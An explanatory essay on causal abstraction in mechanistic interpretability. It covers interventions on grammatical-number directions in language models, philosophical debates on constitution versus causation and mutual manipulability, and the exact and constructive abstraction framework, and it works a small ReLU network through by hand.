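# Causal abstraction in interpretability: whether a high-level variable made up of circuit features can cause a model's behaviour

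## The question: what it means to say that a concept inside a network caused its output

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. These explanations often mention concepts. For instance, when a language model continues "The keys next to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", a researcher might explain that the model represents the subject as plural. This is a causal claim, which implies that the model would have written "is" if it had represented the subject as singular. But plurality is something researchers infer from many of the network's parts together, rather than a part itself, and the interactions among those parts already give a complete causal explanation of the output. Whether such a concept can cause an output, and what evidence would show that it did, are partly experimental questions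 and partly older philosophical questions about causation.

*Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) reports an experiment on BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers looked for where BERT encodes whether a subject is singular or plural, then reflected its internal state to the opposite side, from singular to plural or the reverse. BERT chose the right verb form 91% of the time before the change and the wrong one up to 85% of the time after it.

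Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, found much the same in six other models, ranging from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. In the late layers of each, a single axis controlled the choice between singular and plural verbs. Subject-verb agreement survived when Schiffman kept only this axis and collapsed when Schiffman removed it. Flipping the axis reversed the choice. On the prompt "The key next to the cabinets", the probability of "is" fell from 0.51 to 0.01 and the probability of "are" rose from 0.06 to 0.75. When Schiffman controlled the axis in a similar way during longer passages, one model continued "We hold these truths to be self-evident", from the US Declaration of Independence, with "that all men is created equal". The errors also spread to "has" and "have", which Schiffman had not used to find the axis. Schiffman concludes that the axis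 encodes "a global grammatical-number variable".

### Activations, features and circuits

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers, each of which computes an update from the lists it receives and adds it to them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the running total as a shared channel that every layer reads from and writes to. Within a layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and a second component transforms the information at each token separately. The model uses the final list to compute a score for every possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities. The network's activations are the numbers it computes along the way for a given input, while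 its weights are set by training and stay the same across inputs.

A list of a thousand activations is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a direction in that space gives a rule for combining the activations into one number. For example, if a layer has two activations and the rule is "first minus second", activations of 3 and 1 give a reading of 2, and so do activations of 5 and 3. Schiffman's axis is a rule of this kind that combines hundreds or thousands of activations. Researchers look for directions because a single neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. A feature is a quantity that they read from the activations in this way, along one direction or within a subspace spanned by several, and that they take to carry some information.

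Definitions of "feature" differ on whether a feature must have causal effects. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, call any subspace a feature and require further evidence to show whether it means anything. Barez and colleagues require a feature both to predict a concept and to be causally relevant to it. The stricter definition rules out a feature with no effects, so the looser, geometric one is better for asking whether a feature has any.

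A circuit is a set of parts of the network, along with the connections between them, that produces a given behaviour. In the standard example, the induction circuit, two attention heads together find an earlier occurrence of the current word and raise the probability of whatever came after it, so a model that has read "the cat sat on the mat. The cat" tends to write "sat". The parts of a circuit can be whole components, like these heads, or features. High-level variables are the few simple terms someone uses to describe what a circuit does, such as "the subject is plural".

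### Causes and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that sets its value from the values of other variables. A neural network fits this definition, because its inputs, activations and outputs are variables and the arithmetic specified by its weights provides the rules. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, remark that in an obvious sense researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, and that they can measure and alter its smallest variables with perfect precision, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. But knowing these facts is not enough to understand the network. The complete account of why a model wrote "are" is an enormous sequence of multiplications and additions, and reading it would teach most people nothing about grammar. High-level variables are appealing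 because they could provide an explanation that people can understand.

An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, overriding the rule that normally determines it. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's formal definition, setting X to the value x means replacing the rule for X with "X = x" and leaving every other rule unchanged. The result can differ from that of observing that X has the value x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the standard example of a barometer. Low air pressure causes both a low reading and a storm, so a drop in the needle is evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down with a finger doesn't change the chance of one. In Pearl's notation, P(storm | reading = low) is higher than P(storm), while P(storm | do(reading = low)) is equal to P(storm).

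The interventionist account of causation builds on this difference. In the philosopher James Woodward's version, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Nobody has to be able to carry out the intervention, so the moon's gravity can count as a cause of the tides. Woodward does set four conditions on an intervention. It must be the only thing that fixes X. It must not affect Y by a route that avoids X, as happens in a drug trial when patients recover because they expect the pill to work. It must not come from something that affects Y by such a route. And it must leave the other causes of Y as they were. A researcher can easily meet these conditions by overwriting a single activation and letting the rest of the program run. It is much less clear how to meet them for a variable that consists of other variables.

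Inside a network, too, it is easier to observe a variable than to set it. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read from the activations whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. The probe may be nearly always right even if the network doesn't use that information. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing the block letters of a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

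Joshi and colleagues use Pearl's ladder to sort the possible claims. The lowest rung is for claims that A goes together with B, the next is for claims that changing A changes B, and the highest is for claims that changing A would have changed B for this very input. An explanation of why a model wrote "are" on one occasion is a claim of the highest kind, and Joshi and colleagues regard most such claims about language models as unverifiable at present. That seems too pessimistic for a single activation, since a researcher can run the same prompt again with the activation changed and look at the result. The worry is fair for a concept, because someone must first decide which change to the activations counts as changing plural to singular and nothing else.

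### Two pairs of items

The difficulty is easier to see in a smaller task, which the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use it in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* to ask what it takes for a network to carry out an algorithm. The task is to say whether two pairs of items show the same relation. The answer is yes for two diamonds followed by two smiling faces, because the items match in each pair. It is also yes for a diamond and a circle followed by a smiling and a frowning face, because neither pair matches. It is no for two diamonds followed by a smiling and a frowning face, because only the first pair matches. Humans and chimpanzees can learn to do this, but pigeons so far have not.

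The obvious method uses two intermediate variables. B1 records whether the items in the first pair are the same, and B2 does so for the second pair. The answer is yes when B1 and B2 have the same value and no when they differ. This method is a small causal model. For the two diamonds with the smiling and the frowning face, B1 is "same", B2 is "different" and the answer is no. Setting B1 to "different" and changing nothing else makes the answer yes, even though the diamonds still match. Changing B1 alone reverses the answer whatever the items are, so by the interventionist test B1 causes the answer.

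Suppose next that a trained network performs the task, and that researchers find something in its activations that behaves like B1 (causal abstraction is the theory of what such a match requires). The network has a group of activations, some of whose patterns count as "same" and others as "different", but no separate component that holds B1.

Philosophers call this relation between B1 and the activations supervenience, meaning that B1 cannot change unless the activations change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a painting, whose arrangement of colours and shapes cannot change unless the canvas changes microphysically. The dependence usually runs one way. A pair of diamonds and a pair of circles can produce different activations and still give B1 the same value, just as 3 and 1 gave the same reading as 5 and 3. The low-level state that gives B1 its value on a given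 occasion is the realiser of that value, and one value may have many realisers.

As Bennett (2025) points out in *Supervenience*, a supervenience claim states that some facts constrain others but leaves open why they do. For example, a circle's area and its radius supervene on each other, but they cannot each be what fixes the other. So we can know that B1 supervenes on the activations without knowing whether the activations produce B1, as flipping a switch turns on a light, or add up to it.

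### The puzzle

B1 is nothing more than certain activations. Those activations, together with the others in the same layer, already determine the output, so what is left for B1 to cause?

Philosophers of mind call this the exclusion argument, and they have mostly applied it to beliefs and brain states. Experiments like Schiffman's do not answer it on their own. Flipping the number axis consists of changing a set of activations, so a sceptic who holds that only activations cause anything can accept every result in the paper and still deny that grammatical number caused the output.

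That sentence runs together three questions:

1. Can a high-level variable be a cause at all, when it consists of things that are causes already? No measurement on a particular network will settle this. It depends on what causation is.
2. Does this network have this variable? A network could solve the task with the two pairs by storing an answer for every combination of four items, and then nothing in it would correspond to B1, however good its answers were.
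3. Is the variable the concept that researchers name it after? According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), to speak of features is, at a first pass, to posit a correspondence between something inside the model and a condition outside it that the model exploits. An internal variable may have a perfectly definite effect and yet correspond to some other condition than the one on its label.

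Answering yes to one of these questions does not mean answering yes to the others. Even if high-level variables can be causes and Schiffman's axis is one, it is still unclear what the axis represents. Schiffman read it at the last token before the verb, and found it with a score that compares "are" and "were" with "is" and "was". It might therefore represent the number of the subject or the number of the upcoming verb, which agree in correct English. Schiffman uses the spread of errors to "has" and "have" as evidence that the axis is not a trick that works only for those four verbs. It is good evidence for that, but weaker evidence about whether the axis represents the subject's number or the verb's. The model may also keep the same information elsewhere. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction which steers a behaviour may be just one of several structures that represent the same concept.

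## Constitution and causation: how philosophers tell them apart

Constitution is the non-causal relation between a whole, or its state, and the parts or states that make it up. *Top-down causation without top-down causes* (Craver and Bechtel, 2007) shows how easily people mistake it for causation, using an example from the philosopher Patricia Churchland. A microwave oven heats food by making its molecules move faster. The heat of the food is the average kinetic energy of its molecules, so their motion doesn't produce the heat. The *Betty Crocker Cookbook* mistakenly describes the heat as an effect of the motion, saying that the fast molecules rub together and generate heat through friction. The puzzle about B1, the variable that records whether the first two items match, arises because B1 seems to be related to its activations in the same way that heat is related to moving molecules.

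### How to recognise each relation

Philosophers usually point to three differences between causation and constitution. A cause is distinct from its effect and comes before it, and people can change either one separately, for instance by cutting the connection between them. In constitution, a whole overlaps its parts, is in its state at the same time as they are in theirs, and cannot change state unless some part changes.

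When two things overlap, that is a good reason to deny that one causes the other, but a poor reason to conclude that one constitutes the other. David Lewis pointed out that speaking a sentence does not cause speaking it loudly, because these are not two distinct events. *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2017) gives the example of a car's ashtray, which is part of the car but contributes nothing to its motion. Philosophers therefore use a narrower term, constitutive relevance, for the relation between what a whole does and the activities of the parts that help make up that behaviour. A difference in size doesn't establish constitution either. Craver and Bechtel describe a virus that kills a general, which is ordinary causation because the virus, though much smaller than the general, isn't one of the general's parts.

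Timing is an even less reliable way to tell them apart. Philosophers dispute whether every cause precedes its effect, and two lamps on one switch light up together although neither constitutes the other. In a network, the order of computation serves as the order in time. If B1 is a reading from the activations of layer 10, its value is set as soon as theirs are, before anything in layer 11 is computed. This is consistent with the activations constituting B1, but two unrelated readings from the same layer would also get their values at the same time.

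The most useful test is whether each of two things can be changed without changing the other. Suppose B1 is "same" whenever the first of two activations is larger than the second, and "different" otherwise. With activations of 3 and 1, B1 is "same", and it stays "same" if a researcher raises the 3 to 5. But nobody can make B1 "different" without changing at least one activation, because B1 is only a comparison between them. A switch and a lamp may also change together every time anyone looks, but someone can turn the lamp off without touching the switch by unscrewing the bulb. Seeing two things change together is therefore not enough to show that they can't change separately.

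### Causation between levels

People often say that a whole acts on its parts, or that the parts act on the whole. Craver and Bechtel argue that any sensible claim of this sort combines the claim that some parts cause changes in other parts with the claim that the parts constitute the whole. They call the combination a mechanistically mediated effect.

In one of their examples, a man called Hal starts a game of tennis and his muscle cells begin to use more glucose. Nerve signals make his muscles contract, the contractions use up ATP (the molecule that supplies cells with energy), and the ADP left over allows the reactions that break down glucose to speed up. Each of these causal steps is between parts of Hal. His playing involves the whole of him, and its relation to the steps is constitution rather than causation, because the nerve and muscle activity is part of what his playing consists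 of.

The analysis also applies from lower levels to higher ones. When a general has a heart attack, the heart stops supplying oxygen and the other tissues stop working. That stoppage is the general's death, not a cause of it, so the two count as one effect of the heart attack.

Craver and Bechtel concede that their arguments are not decisive, since someone could widen the notion of causation to cover the relation between a whole and its parts. But they argue that there would be nothing left for the wider notion to explain.

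For the network, this analysis rules out saying that the activations cause B1 or that B1 causes its own activations, but not that B1 causes the answer. The answer is not part of B1, it comes later in the computation, and it can change while B1 stays the same, since it also depends on B2. Craver and Bechtel assume, without argument, that higher-level things have effects. So a sceptic who denies that B1 causes the answer needs an argument beyond the distinction between constitution and causation.

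### Mutual manipulability

Experiments that test which parts are constitutively relevant look much like tests for causes. In memory research, for example, scientists record electrical signals in the hippocampus while an animal learns. They also saturate the connections between hippocampal neurons, or give drugs, to see how this affects learning. In *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, Şerban and Holm (2020) call the recordings top-down experiments and the interference bottom-up.

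Craver's book *Explaining the Brain* (2007) turned this pattern into a theory, the mutual manipulability account. On this account a part's activity is constitutively relevant to what a whole does if it meets three conditions:

1. The part and its activity lie within the whole and its behaviour, in space and time.
2. Some intervention on the part's activity changes the whole's behaviour.
3. Some intervention on the whole's behaviour changes the part's activity.

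Baumgartner and Casini illustrate the account with a moving car. Taking a foot off the accelerator changes what the engine does, and the car slows down. Adding friction from outside slows the car, and the engine works harder. The engine therefore meets all three conditions, while the ashtray meets only the first.

The second condition is meant to exclude side effects. Blood flow in the brain rises during many mental tasks, but people can still do the tasks when something prevents the rise. The third is meant to exclude background conditions. A person needs a heartbeat to complete word puzzles, but changing how they complete the puzzles doesn't change their heartbeat. Someone looking for a circuit would want the same distinctions, because a language model also has parts that merely respond to a task and parts that every task needs.

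### Why nobody can intervene on a whole alone

In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016) argue that Craver's account contradicts Woodward's definition of intervention, on which it is based. Under that definition, an intervention on X can affect Y only through X.

Their example is the mimosa, a plant that moves its leaves in response to touch. Certain cells inside the leaf joints release potassium, lose pressure and collapse. Under the third condition, showing that the potassium release is constitutively relevant to the movement requires an intervention on the movement that changes the release. Touching the leaf seems to be such an intervention.

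Because the movement supervenes on what happens in the cells, whatever causes the movement must also cause a change in the cells. The touch could do this by causing the movement, which then changes the cells, or by changing the cells, which then cause the movement. But either would make a whole and its parts cause and effect, and constitution is supposed to be non-causal. So the touch must affect the movement and the cells by separate routes. Since one route reaches the cells without going through the movement, the touch is not an intervention on the movement with respect to the cells by Woodward's definition.

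The same reasoning applies to any other cause of the movement, and to any other whole, so no intervention can meet Craver's third condition. If that condition is necessary for constitutive relevance, nothing has any constituents.

Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed when it directly changes more than one variable, so that nobody can tell their effects apart. Every intervention on a whole is fat-handed. To change B1, for example, a researcher must change at least one of its activations.

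One solution, proposed by the philosopher Bert Leuridan, is to accept that constitution is a kind of causation that runs in both directions. The cells and the movement would then cause each other at the same moment, which few philosophers working on mechanisms are willing to accept. Another is to use Woodward's later definition of intervention, which makes an exception for variables connected by supervenience. Under this definition, touching the leaf counts as an intervention on the movement even though the touch affects the cells directly. But Woodward's later definition of causation contains the same exception. Since touching the leaf changes both the movement and the cells, the movement counts as a cause of the changes in the cells, so constitution is again treated as causation.

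Baumgartner and Gebharter fix this by requiring that, for X to cause Y, at least one possible intervention changes X strictly before Y changes. The mimosa's movement and the collapse of its cells overlap in time, so neither causes the other. This account is consistent, but if every manipulation reaches the whole and the part by separate routes, the two will change together whether or not one makes up the other. A model that includes constitution then predicts the same data as a model with only common causes, so the data can't show which model is right.

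In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) insist that mutual manipulability was only ever a sufficient condition for constitutive relevance, so a part can be constitutively relevant without meeting it. On that reading, the original argument does not rule out constituents, but it still means that nothing can pass the mutual manipulability test.

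Craver and colleagues have a better reply on fat-handedness. It is normally a fault because either of the two variables that the intervention changes might have produced the result independently. If a drug lowers both blood pressure and anxiety, a trial of that drug alone can't show which change helped the patients, but a trial of a more selective drug might. No more selective intervention could exist for B1 and its activations, so the usual objection does not apply.

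### Turning the objection into a definition

In *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms*, Romero (2015) accepts that interventions on wholes are fat-handed and uses this to explain how levels can be connected without causation between them. Krickel (2018), in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, reconstructs the definition as having two conditions besides parthood. Every intervention on the whole must also directly change one of the components, and every intervention on a component must also directly change the whole.

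Krickel objects that the second half is too strong, because a component can often change without changing the whole. In the B1 example, raising the first activation from 3 to 5 leaves B1 at "same", even though that activation is one of B1's components.

Dropping the second half leaves something close to Baumgartner and Gebharter's own criterion, which requires every intervention on the whole to also directly change some member of a set of parts. Krickel finds this too weak to pick out individual constituents. For example, one blow from a huge hammer may stop a moving car and break its windscreen. The windscreen does nothing to make the car go, but the criterion gives no reason to exclude it from the set.

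The No De-Coupling theory, which Baumgartner and Casini proposed in 2017, contains an answer. On this theory a part is constitutively relevant to a whole's behaviour if and only if it belongs to some set of parts that meets four conditions:

- **Parthood:** the activities of the parts in the set lie within the whole's behaviour in space and time.
- **Coupling:** every cause of the whole's behaviour in the analysis is also, by a separate route, a cause of a change in at least one member of the set.
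- **Minimality:** removing any member from the set would break the coupling.
- **No de-coupling:** the coupling survives whatever further variables anyone adds to the analysis.

The windscreen fails on minimality because a set containing the engine, the transmission and the wheels already covers the ways of changing the car's motion.

On this theory, constitution is the best explanation for repeated failure to change a whole without changing its parts. If the movement of the mimosa and the activity in its cells were only two effects of common causes, someone who kept looking should eventually find a cause of the movement that doesn't affect the cells. No such cause can exist if the cells make up the movement. Baumgartner and Casini infer that no single experiment, however well designed, can establish constitution. But a single experiment can count heavily against the claim that a particular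 set of parts constitutes the whole, if it finds a cause that changes the whole without changing any of those parts.

Şerban and Holm argue that this describes research on memory better than Craver's account does. Krickel doubts that scientists reason this way, and suspects that if a purely causal model always fits the data, they have little reason to look for an extra relation.

That suspicion has some force in biology, where nobody has a formula for a leaf's movement in terms of its cells, but much less for B1. B1 is defined as a comparison of two activations, so arithmetic guarantees that nothing can change B1 without changing at least one of them. The same holds for Schiffman's grammatical-number axis and the activations it combines. Researchers can know this without a long series of failed experiments. But it would be just as true of a randomly chosen formula that had no effect on the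 output, so it doesn't show that B1 or the axis influences the output.

### Between input and output

Craver and colleagues think the trouble began with a misleading picture of the experiments, in which someone intervenes on a whole to change its parts. Their example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs away from a tap on the head. The person who taps the worm intervenes on the input to a process whose output is the worm's retreat. On their revised account, the whole is the process that runs from input to output. A part is constitutively relevant when it lies causally between the two, meaning that the input affects the part and the part affects the output.

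To show this for a particular neuron, they combine three experiments, none of which requires intervening on a whole. In the first, a researcher disables the neuron and taps the worm's head, and the worm doesn't back away as before. In the second, the researcher stimulates the neuron without a tap, and the worm backs away. In the third, the researcher taps the head and records the neuron firing as the worm backs away.

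They also require the neuron's activity to match across the experiments. If a tap makes the neuron fire in bursts, but the researcher stimulates it with a steady train of 80 pulses a second, the two results are about different activities. The activity must match in strength as well as kind. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes the neuron fire faster, but no amount of brushing will kill the neuron, whereas extreme stimulation can.

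Passing all these tests is sufficient for constitutive relevance on this account but not necessary. Removing one kidney may not change the concentration of a patient's blood, because the other kidney compensates. A bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the pedals' axle in place, is another awkward case. The bicycle won't work without it, but pedalling doesn't change the bracket, and nobody can drive the bicycle by stimulating it.

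Baumgartner and Casini (2025) reply in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* that the revision abandons what Craver set out to explain. Every experiment in it tests an ordinary causal link, they argue, so constitutive explanation becomes a kind of causal explanation. The tests also give only sufficient conditions for a part's relevance, so a researcher can't use them to show that a part is irrelevant.

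Baumgartner and Casini also find three meanings in "causally between". It might mean only that a chain of causal links runs from the input through the part to the output. In that case, it is enough to show that the input affects the part and that the part affects the output, so one of the three experiments and the matching requirement are unnecessary. Or it might mean that some particular change in the input can change the output through the part. In that case the tests are too weak, which Baumgartner and Casini prove with an imaginary part that responds to the input only in one background setting and affects the output only in others. If a researcher happens to run each experiment in a favourable setting, the part will pass every test, with matching values, although no change in the input can affect the output through it. To catch this, the researcher has to keep the setting fixed, block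 the other routes, and check whether changing the input still changes the output.

Counting the bicycle bracket as a constituent of cycling seems to require the last meaning, on which something also counts if it merely affects how the process runs. But then gravity and the friction of the road are constituents of cycling too. To exclude them, someone would have to say that the bracket is part of the bicycle and gravity isn't, which relies on a whole again, as the revision was meant to avoid.

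Baumgartner and Casini seem right that causal betweenness is a causal relation. This matters a great deal to someone who thinks that constitution is a separate kind of explanation, but little to someone who wants to know which parts of a worm carry the signal. Krickel's alternative uses both causation and constitution. When a mouse searching a pool for a hidden platform turns left, the turn affects its hippocampus, which then helps it find the platform. The turn and the hippocampal activity are both parts of the same swim, but they are distinct events, so one can cause the other. Experiments test these causal relations between parts, while the relation of each part to the whole swim remains constitution.

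### What a circuit experiment tests

Two constitutive claims are common in work on neural networks and need separate treatment. The first is that activations, or features read from them, make up a high-level variable such as B1. The second is that components make up a model's capacity to do a task, as the two attention heads of the induction circuit make up a model's capacity to continue repeated text.

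A typical circuit experiment on the second of these heads has three parts. First, the researcher disables the head and checks whether the model becomes less likely to continue repeated text. Second, they compare the head's activity on texts with and without repetition. Third, in an interchange intervention, they replace the head's activations with those it has on another text and check whether the model's continuation changes accordingly. The accounts differ on what such an experiment would show.

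| Account | Heads and the capacity to continue repeated text | Activations and B1 |
|---|---|---|
| Craver and Bechtel | The experiment tests causes among the parts. Knowledge of the model's design supplies the claim that the heads are parts of it. | The experiment doesn't address this. To change B1 is to change activations. |
| Mutual manipulability | Disabling the head is a proper bottom-up test. Changing the text is a top-down test only in a loose sense, since it affects the head and the behaviour by separate routes. | No proper top-down test is possible. |
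| No De-Coupling | The experiment is one attempt among many to separate the behaviour from the heads. | The formula for B1 settles the matter without an experiment. |
| Causal betweenness (Craver and colleagues) | The experiment tests this directly. | The experiment doesn't address this. B1 and its activations belong to the same stage of the process, so neither lies between the other and the output. |

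On every account, a circuit experiment is relevant to the claim about components, but the accounts set different standards for success. No De-Coupling is the most demanding. If a researcher could stop the model from continuing repeated text by altering a later layer, while both heads behaved exactly as before, the two heads would not be a complete set of constituents. Causal betweenness does not require a complete set, so a researcher could say that a head is part of the circuit before identifying the other parts.

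A head in a network could pass every test in the same way as the imaginary part. It might respond to repetition in ordinary prose but affect the output only in computer code. If the researcher recorded its activity on prose and disabled it on code, it would seem to belong to a circuit, even though that circuit never operates. The researcher can avoid this mistake by using the same texts throughout, holding the other routes at their original values, and letting the change in the text reach the output only through that head.

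A constitution claim also depends on whether the whole is a capacity or the exercise of that capacity. Baumgartner and Casini point out in their 2025 reply that tapping a worm changes the input to its reaction but not the pattern of reaction, and that changing the pattern would require rewiring its brain. Similarly, a new text changes a language model's input, while further training can change what the model is able to do. Circuit experiments mostly vary texts and activations, so their results concern how the model exercises a capacity on the chosen texts. The weights are like the bicycle bracket in these experiments, because the model can't work without them but changing the text doesn't change them.

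The claim that B1 causes the model's behaviour is harder to defend, because no experiment could change B1 without changing its activations. Baumgartner has used this fact to argue that high-level variables cause nothing.

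## How causal abstraction links two levels of description

Causal abstraction links B1 to its activations by describing the network with two causal models. The variables in one model are the activations, and the variables in the other include B1. A map assigns a value of B1 to each relevant pattern of activations. Because B1 and its activations never appear in the same model, the theory doesn't require an intervention that changes B1 without changing those activations.

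### Why B1 and its activations need separate models

Standard causal models are modular, which means that someone can set any variable without directly setting the others. Without modularity, an effect can't be traced to one variable rather than another, and a model loses modularity if it contains both a whole and its parts. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) gives the example of cholesterol. Blood carries cholesterol mainly in two forms, LDL and HDL, and total cholesterol is roughly their sum. A standard model with all three variables would let a doctor set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180, even though 120 and 70 add up to 190.

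Their own solution is to keep a single model and add constraints, such as "LDL + HDL = total", that every outcome must satisfy. Setting a constrained variable then takes an extra step. Suppose a model of heatstroke records the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, the weather fixes the Celsius variable at 35°C, and heatstroke occurs at 40°C or above. Setting the Fahrenheit variable to 104°F produces a contradiction, because 104°F is 40°C and the weather holds the Celsius variable at 35°C. The modeller must first disconnect the Celsius variable from the weather. The constraint then moves it to 40°C, and the model predicts heatstroke.

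Sometimes a constraint can be met in more than one way. Raising total cholesterol by 10, for example, could mean adding LDL, HDL or some of each. Beckers and colleagues call such an intervention ambiguous.

Causal abstraction uses two models and no constraints. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) defends this choice in a dispute with the same structure as the one about B1. To test for racial discrimination, researchers send employers résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. In one famous study, résumés with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Critics object that if names are part of what makes up race, as some theories of race imply, no causal model can contain both race and names, and the study can't show that race caused anything.

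Mossé and colleagues reply that race belongs in a high-level model, and that things like names, appearance and ancestry belong in a low-level one. Changing someone's race still requires changing something that makes it up, but this is expected when one variable is a coarser description of others, and it no longer breaks either model.

### The equation that both models must satisfy

Two models of the same system can contradict each other, so the theory needs a test of whether they agree. Around 2016, Chalupka and colleagues were developing ways to find large-scale causes in fine-grained measurements, such as weather data. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein and colleagues, 2017) then gave a general definition of agreement, called "exact transformation".

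Let L be the low-level model and H the high-level one, each with a set of permitted interventions. The definition uses two maps. The first, τ, turns a complete state of L, with a value for every variable, into a complete state of H. The second, ω, turns interventions on L into interventions on H. Either map may leave some low-level cases out, but every high-level state and every permitted high-level intervention must have at least one low-level counterpart. Write L_i for the model L under intervention i, and Run(L_i) for the values that all its variables take once it has run. Then H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

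τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

The left side is the high-level state obtained by intervening on the low-level model, running it, and translating the result into high-level terms. The right side is the state obtained by translating the intervention first, then applying it to the high-level model and running that model. The two states must be the same.

For example, suppose someone has trained a bird to peck at anything red. The low-level model contains shades and the high-level model contains colours, and τ maps crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. If the trainer repaints a crimson object cyan, the bird doesn't peck. Under τ, this change becomes a change from red to blue, and the high-level model also predicts no peck. The two models also agree if the trainer repaints a scarlet object turquoise.

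Total cholesterol is an example of a high-level variable that fails the test. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* describes experiments that used diets to change patients' total cholesterol. Some found that raising it increased heart disease, while others found the opposite. The accepted explanation is that LDL is harmful and HDL is protective. In a model that contains only total cholesterol, a diet that adds 10 units of LDL is the same intervention as one that adds 10 units of HDL. The two diets have different effects on the heart, so no rule that predicts heart disease from total cholesterol alone can match both.

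Two models that involve chance can satisfy exact transformation even when their mechanisms don't match, if the probabilities are chosen conveniently. Beckers and Halpern pointed this out in 2019, according to *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026), and their stricter version must hold for every probability distribution over the low-level model's background conditions. For a network that computes its output from its input by fixed arithmetic, this requirement matters less, and Beckers and Halpern's restriction on the maps is more useful.

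### Grouping the low-level variables

In an exact transformation, τ can be almost any function of the entire low-level state. A constructive abstraction must be more orderly, with a separate group of low-level variables for each high-level variable. It consists of two things:

- **A partition.** Each high-level variable X has its own group of low-level variables, and no low-level variable belongs to two groups. One further group collects the low-level variables that the high-level model ignores.
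- **A map π for each group.** It gives the value of X that corresponds to each pattern of values in X's group.

Together these form the alignment map, which determines both τ and ω. τ translates a state by applying each π to its group. ω translates only interventions that set whole groups, by applying each group's π to the values they set. H is a constructive abstraction of L if this τ and ω satisfy the equation.

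So setting B1 means setting its whole group of activations at once. This intervention seemed fat-handed when B1 and the activations were in the same model. Here it changes only one variable in the high-level model, and there is no need to decide how much of its effect is due to B1 and how much to the group.

Geiger and colleagues prove in *Causal Abstraction* that every alignment of this kind amounts to dropping some low-level variables, then merging the rest into groups, and then merging some of the values each group can take.

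### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a tiny network for the task with two pairs of items. Let a diamond or a smiling face be 1, and a circle or a frowning face be 0. The four inputs are x1 to x4. ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers alone. The network has two hidden layers of four units each, then one output, y:

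- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)
- k1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), k2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2), k3 = ReLU(h1 + h2), k4 = ReLU(h3 + h4)
- y = ReLU(k1 + k2 − 0.99 × k3 − 0.99 × k4)

The alignment assigns h1 and h2 to B1, and h3 and h4 to B2. B1 is "same" when h1 and h2 are equal and "different" otherwise, and B2 follows the same rule for h3 and h4. The answer is "yes" when y is at most 0. The high-level model leaves out k1 to k4.

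| First pair | Second pair | h1, h2, h3, h4 | k1, k2, k3, k4 | Sum before the last ReLU | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| two diamonds | two smiling faces | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| diamond, circle | two smiling faces | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| two diamonds | smiling, frowning | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| diamond, circle | smiling, frowning | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98 | 0 | yes |

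All four answers are right. (The paper prints the last two weights as +0.99. With those, two mismatched pairs would give 1.98 and the wrong answer. The formula for a larger version of this network, in *Causal Abstraction*, has the minus signs.)

Right answers alone don't show that the network works the way the high-level model describes. For that, the equation must also hold when someone intervenes on B1. For example, the network answers "no" for two diamonds with a smiling and a frowning face. In the high-level model, setting B1 to "different" changes the answer to "yes". The corresponding intervention in the network sets h1 to 1 and h2 to 0 and leaves the inputs unchanged. The first hidden layer is then 1, 0, 1, 0, as in the last row of the table, and the network also answers "yes".

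Setting h1 to 0 and h2 to 1 would have worked too, since that pattern also counts as "different". The 16 possible inputs produce three patterns of h1 and h2. A complete check of interventions on B1 tries each pattern on each input, which takes 48 runs. All of them succeed because the later layers use only the sum of h1 and h2, which is 0 whenever B1 is "same" and 1 whenever it is "different".

The larger version has three shapes, 81 possible inputs and 24 hidden neurons. Geiger and colleagues checked by computer that the equation holds for 6,561 interventions on one of its two intermediate variables and for 531,441 on both at once.

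### Activations that no input produces

The rule "equal means same" works for every state that the small network reaches by itself. It fails if a researcher sets h1 and h2 to other numbers. With both at 5, the rule makes B1 "same", but their sum is 10, and the network responds as though the first pair didn't match. If the second pair matches, for instance, the sum before the last ReLU is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the answer is "no".

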